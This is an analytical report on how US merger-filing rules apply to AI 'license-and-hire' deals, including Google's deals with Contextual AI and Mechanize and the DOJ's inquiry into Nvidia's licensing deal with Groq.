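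The main theoretical work on hoarding talent is *Startup Acquisitions: Acquihires and Talent Hoarding* (2023) by the economists Jean-Michel Benkert, Igor Letina and Shuo Liu. In their model, either of two competing companies can take over a startup in a different market. Because the startup's team would make either company stronger, one may take the team partly to keep it from the other, even when the team would be more productive if it stayed where it was. In the model, this can leave consumers worse off and make the hired employees' jobs less secure.

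The model does not estimate how often this happens. It also leaves out the harm the agencies stressed in their request, because its startup does not compete with either company. Windsurf resembles the model's startup in one respect, since OpenAI had tried to buy it before Google hired its leaders. But Varun Mohan's leading role at Google suggests that Google hired him for more than keeping him away from OpenAI.

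CCIA cites several other studies, mostly on related but different questions. One found that enforcing non-compete clauses reduces patenting by 16% to 19%. That supports letting people change jobs, but a non-compete lasting months or years is very different from a 30-day wait. Another found that young companies can still cite and build on a startup's patents after a technology company buys it. Patents are public, but much of an AI startup's knowledge is in unpublished code and its staff's experience.

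CCIA also relies on two FTC inquiries. In the first, the FTC examined more than 600 unreported acquisitions that Alphabet and four other technology companies made from 2010 to 2019, before any of the current AI deals. According to CCIA, the FTC did not find systemic harm to competition. The second inquiry led to a January 2025 staff report on partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, which differ from license-and-hire deals. Neither inquiry measured what happened to competition after a license-and-hire deal, and the few such deals so far are too recent and too varied for a reliable estimate of their effect.

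### Whether a rule has followed

On May 18, eight days before comments closed, the FTC asked the Fifth Circuit to pause its appeal over the longer form while the agency considered new rules. DLA Piper's *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now, new proposed changes* (2026) quotes the FTC's "current aim" of publishing "any notice of proposed rulemaking" by the end of the year, wording that did not commit the FTC to proposing a rule. The court paused the appeal through December 31, and the FTC must report on its progress every 60 days.

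Some supporters of stronger enforcement wanted the FTC to keep defending the longer form. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Letter re HSR Rule Litigation* (2026) urged officials to pursue the appeal vigorously. The Chamber of Commerce, which had won the lawsuit, objected in its comment to basing a new form on one that a court had struck down.

As of December 5, 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a proposed rule. Any proposal may leave out license-and-hire deals. A&O Shearman notes that in 2023 the FTC proposed asking filers for labor market information, then dropped the idea from the final rule. The firm expects the agencies to struggle to write a rule for these deals that passes the cost-benefit test.

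A rule would also take time. The drug patent rule took 16 months to go from proposal to effect, and A&O Shearman expects new HSR rules to take effect in early to mid-2028. Until then, companies deciding whether to report a license-and-hire deal have the same regulations to follow as Google did when it made its deal with Character.AI.

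## May to September 2026: the Contextual AI and Mechanize deals

While the agencies were considering whether to make license-and-hire deals reportable, Google made two more, with Contextual AI and the coding startup Mechanize. Press sources put the price of the Contextual AI deal below the filing threshold, so Google might not have had to file even if it had bought the company. The price under discussion for the Mechanize deal was more than 11 times the threshold.

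### What Contextual AI built

Contextual AI sells software that answers questions using a company's own documents. The software relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches the documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model. The model uses the passages to write an answer and can cite them.

Douwe Kiela, Contextual's co-founder and chief executive, belonged to the Meta research team that invented RAG in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Contextual AI nabs $80M for its ‘RAG 2.0’ platform* (2024). He and Amanpreet Singh started the company in 2023. Developers of RAG systems often connect an already trained search component and language model without changing either. Contextual trained the two together as one system and called the approach RAG 2.0, according to *Forget RAG Pipelines*, a page about the company by the conference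 organizer AI Engineer. Its customers, which include Qualcomm and HSBC, use the software to investigate logs, answer technical questions and extract data from documents.

Contextual AI's *Company News* lists a $20 million seed round in June 2023 and an $80 million Series A in August 2024, for a total of $100 million. The venture firm Greycroft, which had backed the founders from the start, led the Series A and took a board seat, according to Vu (2024) in *Leading Contextual AI's Series A*. The investment arms of Nvidia, Snowflake and HSBC also joined the round, as did Jeff Bezos's investment company.

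Contextual announced a partnership with Google's cloud business in August 2023, well before Google hired its researchers. Google Cloud's *Contextual AI* describes the startup as a partner that built on existing models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, which it ran on Google's servers. Contextual was therefore both a Google customer and a possible competitor in business software. Character.AI had competed with Google in building the largest models before its deal, but Contextual looks less like that kind of competitor.

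### The deal and its two prices

On May 19, 2026, a week before the agencies' comment period closed, Bloomberg reported that DeepMind had reached a deal to license Contextual's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including Kiela (Bloomberg Law, *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal*, 2026). The people who described the deal, who spoke anonymously because the information was not public, said Google had agreed to pay Contextual roughly $100 million.

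Reuters reported a lower figure the same day, citing one person familiar with the matter who said Alphabet had paid Contextual $80 million to $90 million (Babu and Cai, *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says*). Google declined to comment, and Contextual did not immediately respond.

Bloomberg had more than one source and Reuters had one, but that is a weak reason to prefer Bloomberg's higher figure. The accounts may also be compatible, since Bloomberg's sources described what Google had agreed to pay and Reuters' source described what it had paid. A later installment could explain the gap, and rounding could explain part of it.

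Both figures cover money that went to Contextual, so they probably leave out what Google is paying the researchers. In the Windsurf deal, by contrast, about half of the reported $2.4 billion was apparently for pay. Google's total cost for the Contextual deal could be well above $100 million.

Babu and Cai do not say what Contextual did with the money. If it passed everything on to its investors, they would have recovered roughly the $100 million they had put in by Bloomberg's figure, or 10% to 20% less by Reuters'. Either result would be closer to the Adept deal, in which investors roughly broke even, than to the Character.AI deal, in which they made a large profit. But Contextual also needed money to keep operating, so its investors may have received less.

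It is also unclear whether the Contextual license is exclusive. Babu and Cai call Google's licenses from Windsurf and Character.AI non-exclusive but do not describe the Contextual license that way. Google's other licenses of this kind suggest that this one is non-exclusive too.

Contextual stayed in business, at least at first. According to AI Engineer, the remaining product team would stay on under an interim chief executive, Jay Chen. Neo4j's page for a conference talk, *Emil Eifrem at HumanX 2026*, also lists Chen as interim chief executive, and it seems to predate press reports of the deal. If so, Kiela had handed over the job before the public learned he was leaving, although Bloomberg and Reuters still called him chief executive. The companies may have been preparing the deal for some weeks by then.

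The researchers left Contextual and the product staff stayed, so the company could keep serving customers with its existing system, much as Character.AI kept its chatbots running after its founders left. But it would find it harder to develop the next version. Whether Contextual is still "competitively viable", in the agencies' phrase, depends on how much its customers care about new research compared with reliable software and support.

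### Whether a purchase of Contextual would have needed a filing

Babu and Cai wrote that antitrust regulators increasingly view deals like this one as attempts to evade merger rules. However, this deal may not have avoided a filing, because the reported prices are below the 2026 notification threshold of $133.9 million. Bloomberg's figure is about 75% of the threshold, and Reuters' range is 60% to 67%. If Google had bought all of Contextual's shares for either amount, the parties would not have had to notify the agencies or wait before closing.

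Even if the license was exclusive and the agencies therefore counted it as an asset, its price would still have been below the threshold.

But Google paid for a license and the chance to hire some of the staff, and the whole company might have cost more. Contextual does not appear to have announced a valuation in 2024, but the size of its funding round allows a rough estimate. A startup's valuation after a round equals the amount invested divided by the share of the company the investors receive. If the $80 million round had valued Contextual at $133.9 million or less, the new investors would have received about 60% of the company or more. Investors in a round like this more often take about a fifth, which would have implied a valuation of around $400 million. So in 2024 the company was almost certainly worth more than the filing threshold.

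A buyer in 2026 would have looked at what the company was worth by then, which could have been much less. Fast-growing startups do not usually let their chief executive and research team go for about what their investors put in. The reported payment also covered much of what Google wanted, so buying the whole company would have added the price of what Google left behind, mainly the product business and its customers. To bring the total above the threshold, that remainder would have had to be worth more than $33.9 million at Bloomberg's figure, or more than $53.9 million at the bottom of Reuters' range. A software business with customers such as Qualcomm and HSBC could be worth that much, but outsiders cannot be sure without its revenue figures.

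A deal worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million requires a filing only if the companies also meet the size-of-person test. Contextual had last raised money almost two years earlier and may have spent most of it. If its total assets and annual sales were both below $26.8 million, Google could have bought it at any price in that range without filing.

The structure therefore avoided a filing only if Contextual would otherwise have sold for more than $133.9 million and was large enough to meet the size-of-person test. Neither is publicly known, so the structure may have made no difference to reporting.

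In January 2026, Google bought Common Sense Machines but licensed technology from Hume AI. Those choices fit the theory that antitrust filing rules influence how Google structures its deals. The Contextual deal fits less well, because Google chose a license even though an acquisition may also have been too small to require a filing.

Google could have had other reasons. Venture investors usually have the right to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything from a sale. If Google had bought Contextual for $100 million, the investors could have received nearly all of the money, and Google would have had to pay the researchers separately to keep them. With a license and job offers, Google could decide how much to pay the company and each person it wanted. It also avoided taking on a product team and customer contracts that DeepMind, a research lab, may not have wanted.

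Even if an ordinary acquisition would not have required a filing, the deal's structure lets Google argue that it acquired no stock or assets and that Section 7 does not apply. That argument would matter only if an agency had a plausible case that the deal harmed competition. Such harm would be hard to show for a startup of Contextual's size unless it was unusually important to its customers.

### Controlling stakes and the filing rules

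When a buyer acquires voting shares in a corporation, the filing rules depend mainly on what the shares are worth. Control is not the general test, although Babu and Cai, like many others, explain the lack of a review by contrasting these deals with "acquisitions that would give the buyer a controlling stake". If Google bought 12% of a corporation worth $1.5 billion, its shares would be worth $180 million. Google would probably have to file if the corporation met the size-of-person test, even though a 12% stake would be far from control.

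Conversely, a buyer can take complete control of a company without filing if the price is low enough. For example, Google could have bought every share of Contextual for $100 million without filing. The confusion may come from the rule for partnerships and limited liability companies, where control does matter.

The low price of the Contextual deal might have been enough to spare Google an antitrust filing, even if Contextual had not stayed independent. Stakes that don't give the buyer control can also require a filing.

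### Mechanize

Mechanize makes training material for AI systems that write software. Tamay Besiroglu, its chief executive until the deal, had co-founded Epoch AI, a research institute that measures what AI models can do. He and two other former Epoch researchers launched Mechanize in April 2025, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026).

The company said it wanted to "enable the full automation of the economy", and its website described the potential market by adding up the wages of workers worldwide. Fortune reported that social media users ridiculed Besiroglu for this and questioned Epoch's integrity.

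In practice, Mechanize does narrower work, building environments in which a coding agent can practice. Dina describes each one as containing a written task, a working body of code, and a grader that checks the result. The agent attempts the task many times, and the developer uses the grades to train the model toward attempts that succeed. Mechanize began with software because a program can check whether code works, whereas much other office work is harder to grade automatically. It also makes tests of an agent's current ability, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

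Earlier in 2026, Mechanize said it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Its backers included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Business Insider reported on August 5 that Google was in talks with Mechanize. According to Dina's account of that report, four people familiar with the talks said the deal would be worth more than $1.5 billion. Google would take a non-exclusive license to Mechanize's technology and hire some of its roughly 35 employees to evaluate and develop Google's models. The terms could still change. Both companies declined to comment.

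Google wanted to improve its coding agents. SiliconANGLE writes that people in the industry generally considered them weaker than Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which many businesses had adopted. Google had made the Windsurf deal for the same purpose a year earlier, but Windsurf's main product was a code editor, while Mechanize worked on training the models themselves.

Business Insider reported on September 11 that the deal was complete. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized the report the next day in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had joined DeepMind in August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly joined too. Most of the recruits were working on mid-training, a stage between a model's first training on a very large body of text and its final tuning.

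The evidence for these facts varies in quality. Besiroglu states on his public profile that he works at DeepMind. The number of engineers comes from press reports. Reports of the price and the non-exclusive license come from unnamed people who described talks in August, before the parties had settled the terms. IT之家 says that the financial terms are now public but gives only the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks, so it may have mistranslated a statement that the terms were not public. The final price could differ from that figure.

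Mechanize has a new chief executive and expected to continue its other business, although IT之家 says it has lost its founding team. Besiroglu and more than ten engineers would make up at least a third of a staff of 35, a larger share than Google took from Character.AI or Windsurf but a smaller one than Microsoft took from Inflection.

### Whether a purchase of Mechanize would have needed a filing

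The result of the threshold test is much clearer for Mechanize. A price of $1.5 billion is 11 times the $133.9 million threshold and nearly three times the $535.5 million above which the parties must file whatever their size. If Google had bought the company for that amount, both sides would have had to notify the agencies and wait before closing, unless an exemption applied.

Uncertainty about the final price hardly affects this. The price would have had to fall by 64% from the $1.5 billion discussed in the talks before the size-of-person test became relevant, and by 91% before it fell below the threshold. Even if half of the $1.5 billion was for pay, as in the Windsurf deal, the remaining $750 million would still have been above both levels.

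A purchase of Mechanize at the $500 million valuation, however, might not have needed a filing. That price is above the basic threshold but below $535.5 million, so the size-of-person test would have applied. Mechanize had announced only $9.1 million in funding, and unless it had substantial revenue from its training environments, it could have been too small to meet the test.

Google reportedly discussed paying three times Mechanize's valuation. At that price, it had to either buy the company and file a premerger notification, or use a structure in which it acquired no shares or other reportable assets.

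The structure also saved time. Besiroglu joined DeepMind in August. If the companies had instead signed a purchase agreement on August 5, the day of the first report, and filed at once, the usual 30-day wait would have kept Google from taking over the company until September 4, unless the agencies ended the wait early. A second request could have delayed the purchase into 2027. By then, the training methods might have been out of date, and Anthropic or OpenAI might have hired some of the engineers.

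This gives the agencies a better starting point under the avoidance rule than the Contextual deal does. They could point out that a purchase at the same price would certainly have required a filing, and that there was a benefit to skipping the waiting period. They could also ask why Google would pay more for a non-exclusive license and part of the staff than investors thought the whole company was worth.

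Google could respond that the $500 million valuation is weak evidence of what Mechanize was worth, because it came from a $9.1 million round in which investors bought less than 2% of the company. Investors may buy a small stake in a promising company at a valuation that nobody would pay for the whole, and a large AI developer may value a team far more than a financial investor would. The $1.5 billion may also include several years of pay, which is not part of the value of Mechanize's shares.

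Google could also cite the Contextual deal, where it used the same structure even though a purchase at the reported price would not have required a filing. This suggests that Google finds the structure useful for reasons other than avoiding a filing. The agencies could reply that Google had grown used to the structure in larger deals, or that buying all of Contextual would have cost enough to require a filing. They would still have to satisfy the other half of the avoidance rule, which concerns a transaction's substance.

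The UK's CMA treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, so a license-and-hire structure alone would not put a deal with Mechanize beyond the CMA's reach. The deal would still have to meet one of the UK's size tests. IT之家's claim that such deals let a large technology company avoid merger review by the FTC and the CMA is therefore too broad for the UK, even if one accepts it for the American filing system.

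### Competition and a future filing rule

A filing would have given the agencies a chance to review the Mechanize deal, but they might not have found a problem. Mechanize offers environments that AI developers need to train models, so it is more like a supplier than a competitor, and it has no rival to Gemini. The concern would be that Google's competitors could lose access to those environments or get worse ones.

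A non-exclusive license lets Mechanize keep selling to others. But its remaining staff would have to maintain and extend the environments without the founders. Some customers may also not want to share their plans with a company whose former chief executive works at Google. Scale AI lost customers after its deal with Meta, although Meta's continuing stake in Scale gave them a stronger reason to leave than Google's license gives Mechanize's customers.

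The Mechanize deal's effect on competition depends largely on how easily other developers could get similar environments elsewhere or build their own. Mechanize was little more than a year old and had about 35 employees, which suggests that a capable group can enter this business quickly. The $1.5 billion price suggests that such groups are rare, or at least that Google was in a hurry. Investigators would need evidence from customers that is not public to determine which of these mattered more.

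Whether a future filing rule would cover the two deals depends on its details. If the rule required a filing for any deal that combined a license, a founder's departure and a total payment above the threshold, it would cover the Mechanize deal at any price near the one in the talks.

The Contextual deal included a license and a founder's departure, but the reported payment is below the rule's threshold. The deal could reach the threshold if the rule also counted the researchers' pay. With 20 researchers, pay packages would have to average $1.7 million using Bloomberg's figure for the payment, or about $2.7 million using the bottom of Reuters' range. Either average is plausible for experienced AI researchers over several years.

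A rule that counted pay would therefore reach many more deals of Contextual's size. Oddly, it would require a filing for some of these license-and-hire deals even when buying the entire startup would not require one. A rule that excluded pay would avoid this problem, and the companies in the Mechanize deal would have had to relabel more than 90% of the money as pay to escape that rule.

### Alphabet's license-and-hire deals compared

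The dollar figures in press accounts do not always cover the same things. *Google to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Staff, IP* (Kruppa, Mascarenhas and Woo) describes the Windsurf figure as the price of people and technology, while Babu and Cai call the same amount license fees. The Contextual figures cover only payments to the company. The Mechanize figure comes from talks, not a final agreement.

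The amounts in the table are therefore only roughly comparable. The agencies can investigate a deal without announcing it, so "None known" in the last column means only that no inquiry has become public.

| Startup and date | Reported payment | People hired | License | The startup afterward | Known US inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders; 30 of about 130 employees moved | Non-exclusive | Kept its chatbots; reportedly stopped building its own models | DOJ inquiry reported in May 2025; no announced outcome |
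| Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion, apparently half of it for pay | Chief executive, co-founder and research staff, probably about 50 people in all | Non-exclusive | Cognition agreed to buy it three days later | None known |
| Hume AI, January 2026 | Not public | Chief executive and about seven engineers | Non-exclusive | Planned to continue independently | None known |
| Contextual AI, May 2026 | Roughly $100 million according to Bloomberg Law; $80 million to $90 million according to Babu and Cai | Chief executive and other researchers, more than 20 people in all | Probably non-exclusive | Product team was to stay under an interim chief executive | None known |
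| Mechanize, August to September 2026 | More than $1.5 billion in talks; final terms undisclosed | Chief executive and more than ten engineers | Non-exclusive, according to reports of the talks | Expected to continue under a new chief executive | None known |

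## June to December 2026: the Nvidia and Groq investigation

On June 18, 2026, a month after the Contextual AI deal, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told the news service MLex (2026) that his agency had "gotten better" at finding out about license-and-hire deals before they close and was studying whether its existing tools were sufficient. He did not name any deals or explain how the FTC learns of deals that companies don't have to report.

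Learning of a deal early helps the FTC less than a filing would. A filing keeps the companies from closing for about a month, or longer if the agency demands more documents. Without one, the FTC can ask questions, but the companies can close before it has the answers unless they agree to wait or a judge orders them to. The FTC needs evidence to persuade a judge, so a few weeks' warning helps far more than a day's. Google made the Windsurf deal within hours of OpenAI's exclusivity ending, which left almost no time for anyone to object.

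Even a short warning has some value because, until the deal closes, the researchers still work for the startup and have not shared its plans with the buyer. A court then only has to keep things as they are. Ferguson acknowledged that completed deals can be hard to unwind.

He also told companies to stop looking for "clever ways to get around the antitrust laws" because his FTC would not hold up legal deals. Seven weeks later, the press reported that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize for more than $1.5 billion, with the same structure as before.

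In the interview, Ferguson called the market for large language models "so competitive right now" and said companies were more likely to acquire technology to improve their own products than to eliminate a rival. He said he was ready to act if documents showed otherwise. His remarks don't bind the Commission, but Google's lawyers would surely quote them in its defense if the FTC challenged one of Google's deals.

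The DOJ was already investigating a much larger deal between the chip companies Nvidia and Groq, but the press did not report the investigation until September.

### What Nvidia paid for

Groq, founded in 2016, designed chips for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer users' requests. Nvidia is the dominant supplier of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most developers use to train models and many use to run them. On December 24, 2025, the companies announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that Nvidia would build Groq's chip design into future products and that some Groq executives would join Nvidia to help. They included Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder and chief executive. Groq was to continue independently under a new chief executive.

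Early press accounts put the price at about $20 billion, and many later ones repeat that figure. Nvidia's annual report gives a lower one. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year, for a total of $17 billion. The remaining $3 billion may be pay for the people Nvidia hired, which accountants usually treat as an employment cost rather than part of a purchase price, but Nvidia has not confirmed this. The $17 billion is the better figure for the payment to Groq itself, and is about two and a half times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued the whole company three months earlier.

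Nvidia's accounts suggest that it saw the deal as the purchase of a business. It recorded only $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, which is what remains of the price after accountants have valued everything they can identify separately. Under US accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it has acquired a business. Goodwill typically includes the value of a team that already works together. In its accounts for the quarter ended July 26, Nvidia (2026) listed the $986 million it still owed as "accrued purchase consideration" for Groq's non-exclusive license.

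Groq's investors had received payouts by late May, with a final distribution expected soon, according to Reuters' *Groq targets $650 million fundraise after Nvidia licensing deal, Axios reports* (2026). Groq then asked them to invest in what Axios called "Groq 2.0", a business shifting from hardware to inference services. The company raised $650 million in June and $350 million in August. The August round valued it at $3.5 billion, according to Groq (2026), or about half its value before the deal.

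Groq is not an empty shell if it is worth $3.5 billion, although $1 billion of that may be the money it had just raised. Its business has changed, however. *Groq Raises $350M to Expand AI Cloud With NVIDIA Infrastructure* (Ticong, 2026) describes how Groq spent years selling an alternative to GPUs and is now expanding a cloud service that runs partly on Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia also planned to invest in the August round, so Groq's former competitor may become its licensee, supplier and shareholder.

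### The senators' letter to Nvidia

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on March 19, 2026, arguing that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name" (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They had included the Groq deal in their February letter to the agencies, but they wrote much more about competition in this one.

They wrote that Nvidia controlled roughly 90% of the market for high-end data center GPUs and that Groq was an emerging threat in inference, where Nvidia faced more competition than in training. They cited two sources with an interest in Groq's success. A Groq investor said in 2024 that customers found its chips "meaningfully, meaningfully faster and cheaper" than Nvidia's, and Groq itself claimed that its chips used up to ten times less energy.

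Their account of OpenAI is better evidence. They cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had considered Groq's chips for some inference work and that the talks were "shut down" after the Nvidia deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. If the report is right, a very large customer was looking for an alternative to Nvidia and lost one. The order of events does not prove that OpenAI would have bought from Groq or that it had no other supplier.

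The senators argued that although the license was non-exclusive, the technology had lost much of its value for other companies because the people who would have improved it now worked for Nvidia. Fridman and Pittock had made similar arguments about AI startups in general. The argument may be stronger for chips, since a design that nobody updates falls further behind with each new generation of competing hardware. But another chipmaker with its own engineers could still develop Groq's design if Groq was willing to license it.

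They asked Huang why Nvidia had licensed the technology and hired the staff instead of buying the company, and whether it had done so to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They also asked what percentage of Groq's workforce it had hired or would hire, and whether other companies could still license the chip designs. They gave him until April 3 to reply but could not compel him to answer.

An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted by Catenaa, denied that the company had acquired Groq and called the startup "separate and independent". The spokesperson said Nvidia had bought a non-exclusive license and hired engineers. The statement doesn't explain why Nvidia chose this structure.

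### The DOJ investigation

On September 9, the New York Times reported that the DOJ was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) attributes the newspaper's account to two people familiar with the matter. They said the department had opened the investigation shortly after the deal was announced in December and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. An earlier version of the Reuters story, by Méndez, called the request a "formal demand". That wording suggests a civil investigative demand, which Nvidia would be legally required to answer, but neither version uses the term.

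Bloomberg's sources gave a slightly different history. Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq* summarizes Bloomberg's report that the DOJ had been looking into possible antitrust violations by Nvidia since 2024, and that the questions about Groq became part of that investigation earlier in 2026. The two accounts are compatible if the department first looked at the deal on its own and then added it to the larger case. That case was already under way in 2024, when King and Nylen reported in *Nvidia slapped with subpoena as legal challenges mount* that the DOJ had sent subpoenas to Nvidia and other companies.

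Techzine also writes that the companies did not file the deal for review. Merger filings are confidential, so the claim presumably comes from Bloomberg's sources, but it fits Nvidia's position that it did not acquire Groq.

The Times' sources said the DOJ could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to unwind the deal. They also said the department had reached no conclusion and might clear the companies, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*. Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo called the deal an example of the American system working as designed, promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs. He said inventors and employees should be free to move on to something new, and that the law exists to protect that freedom. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* fairly objects that his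 statement defends the deal's result without addressing whether Nvidia designed the deal to avoid scrutiny.

The sources expect a fine but don't expect the deal to be undone, which suggests that the DOJ is mainly considering a case over the missing filing. A fine is the usual remedy for failing to file. In a case over harm to competition, the government would normally ask a court to undo the deal or change its terms.

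### Proving a failure to file

The DOJ would first have to show that Nvidia acquired something the HSR Act covers. Value would not be an issue, since $17 billion is more than 130 times the Act's threshold at the time of the deal.

In the 1999 exchange about a prescription drug, FTC staff let a company subtract the value of its non-exclusive licenses from the price and count what was left. If the DOJ applied that method to the Groq deal, using the $2.5 billion valuation of the technology in Nvidia's accounts, more than $14 billion would remain. Nvidia would have to explain what it bought with that money, and the DOJ could argue that it bought a business, which is an asset.

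Nvidia could reply that accounting rules serve a different purpose. They test whether a buyer has obtained a working set of people and resources, which is closer to the UK's test for an "enterprise" than to the American list of securities, controlling interests and assets. Goodwill is also only a remainder, and it includes any extra profit Nvidia expected to make by combining Groq's designs with its own products. Groq never owned that profit and could not have sold it. Groq did not own its engineers either, and they chose to change jobs. Most importantly, the FTC's staff had said for decades that a non-exclusive license is not an asset, and in March 2026 the agencies were still asking the public whether the rules covered these deals. A judge might well hesitate to punish a company for following the staff's published view.

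To get around this, the DOJ could use the avoidance rule, but it would need evidence of purpose, and Nvidia's emails and board papers would matter most. The department could also point to a pattern of similar deals. The senators noted that Nvidia had licensed technology from Enfabrica, a maker of networking technology for AI chips, in September 2025. The Next Web reports that Nvidia later used a similar structure with Poolside, an AI coding startup, paying $6 billion to license its "model factory" and hiring 109 of its staff. The Next Web argues that this repetition makes it harder to treat each deal as an isolated commercial decision.

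The pattern shows that Nvidia favors this deal structure, but it doesn't show why. Nvidia may prefer to hire engineers without taking over a startup's other business, such as Groq's cloud service, which competes with some of Nvidia's own customers. Nvidia also makes ordinary purchases. PYMNTS's *US Justice Department Examines Nvidia’s $17 Billion Groq Deal* (2026) links to a report that Nvidia planned to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for $12.9 billion. A purchase of that size would normally need a filing. Google can likewise point to Wiz as an ordinary purchase.

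A purchase of assets can require a filing without any change of control, so Nvidia needs to show that it acquired no assets. The Next Web describes a further obstacle, that antitrust law generally concerns changes in control of a company and a non-exclusive license does not transfer control, but this overstates Nvidia's advantage.

If the DOJ won, the fine would be tiny relative to Nvidia's profits. At the maximum daily rate, the fine for a violation that began on December 24, 2025 would have reached about $18 million by December 5, 2026. Nvidia earned that much about every 40 minutes in the quarter that ended in July, when it reported net income of $59.7 billion. The legal theory behind the fine would matter far more to other companies than the amount.

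### Proving harm to competition

Under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the DOJ would face the same dispute over whether Nvidia acquired an asset, and would then have to show that the deal may substantially lessen competition. The evidence on competition is stronger than for any of Google's deals. Nvidia already dominated a neighboring market, Groq sold a competing product, and a major customer reportedly stopped talking to Groq because of the deal. Groq then switched from selling an alternative to Nvidia's chips to running a cloud service that uses them.

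The case would depend heavily on how a court defined the market. Nvidia's 90% share is of high-end data center GPUs, which developers use for training as well as inference. The senators themselves wrote that the inference market was more competitive, and they gave no figure for Groq's share of it. Customers can also run models on chips from AMD, Google and others. Groq's $6.9 billion valuation shows only that investors expected it to grow. If Groq had won only a small part of the market, the DOJ would have to show that this growth was likely.

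Nvidia could also point out that it put Groq's technology to use. On March 16, 2026, less than three months after the deal, it announced an inference processor that incorporates Groq's design. Nvidia can manufacture and sell far more chips than Groq could, so more customers may benefit from the technology. This is a good answer to any claim that Nvidia bought the technology to keep it off the market, but a weaker one to the ordinary objection to a merger between competitors, which is that customers can no longer use one supplier's offer to get better terms from the other.

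A monopolization case under Section 2 of the Sherman Act would avoid the dispute over assets, and Nvidia's 90% share would help the government prove monopoly power. The DOJ could present the Groq deal, alongside other practices it has reportedly been examining since 2024, as evidence that Nvidia had shut out competitors. Bloomberg's report that the Groq questions had become part of the larger investigation is consistent with this approach but does not show that the department has chosen it.

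Section 7 clearly covers purchases of stock, so Nvidia could not defend a purchase of Groq shares by arguing that it had acquired nothing. Nvidia's planned investment in Groq might still not require a filing, because Groq is now a limited liability company and Nvidia's stake may not give it control.

### What a result would mean for Alphabet

Google's deals with Character.AI, Windsurf and Mechanize have the same basic structure as Nvidia's deal with Groq, and their reported prices were all far above the filing threshold. If a court accepted that a non-exclusive license and a hired team together amount to an acquisition of assets, Google would have trouble explaining why it had not filed for these three deals. The DOJ was already asking the same question about Character.AI in 2025. The Contextual AI deal would be at less risk because its reported price is below the threshold.

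A ruling based on the avoidance rule would threaten Alphabet less, because it would depend on Nvidia's reasons for choosing the structure, and the DOJ would need separate evidence of Google's. The agencies could check whether Alphabet recorded goodwill from its deals, as Nvidia did, but goodwill would be better evidence of a deal's substance than of its purpose.

A settlement is more likely than a ruling, given how past cases over avoiding merger filings ended. It would not set a binding precedent, and Nvidia would probably deny wrongdoing. But the DOJ would have to file a complaint explaining why the deal required a filing, and lawyers would use that complaint as a guide for later deals. Google could then file voluntarily and wait for review, restructure its deals, or carry on and risk a fine it could easily afford.

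If the DOJ instead cleared Nvidia, the effect on Google would depend on the department's reasons, which it might not publish. The decision would protect Google's deals too if the department concluded that the structure falls outside the HSR Act, but not if it concluded only that Nvidia had good business reasons for using that structure.

The evidence on competition would be harder to apply to Google. Nvidia has a commanding share of the AI chip market, while Google competes with several strong AI model developers, as Judge Mehta found in the search case. Google's search monopoly would not by itself show that hiring a coding team harmed competition in coding tools. The startups' outcomes also differ. Windsurf's product stayed on the market under a Google competitor. Character.AI is closer to Groq, because each kept its customers but reportedly stopped building the technology that had made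 it a rival to the buyer.

The share of employees hired can't be compared, because Nvidia has not published the figure for Groq that the senators requested.

No inquiry into the Contextual AI or Mechanize deal is publicly known, but one may exist. The press first reported the Groq investigation more than eight months after Nvidia's deal, and the Character.AI inquiry more than nine months after Google's. By early December 2026, less than seven months had passed since the Contextual AI deal and about four since Besiroglu left Mechanize for DeepMind.

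### The position in early December

As of December 5, 2026, neither agency appears to have brought a case against a license-and-hire deal. The rules on what companies must report are the same as when Google made its deal with Character.AI.

Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision weakened the FTC's independence and left it as answerable to the White House as the DOJ is. Either agency's decisions about large technology companies may therefore depend more on the president's views. The Times noted that Huang has close ties to President Trump, who took him to a summit with China's leader in May, according to Free Press Journal. There is no public evidence that this has affected the Groq investigation.

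The FTC has also stopped challenging mergers before its own administrative judges and now does so only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. A federal judge would therefore hear any FTC merger challenge to a license-and-hire deal from the start, including the argument over what counts as an asset. The agencies' lawyers would face this new legal question after a loss of experienced staff at both the FTC and the DOJ, which Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* describes.

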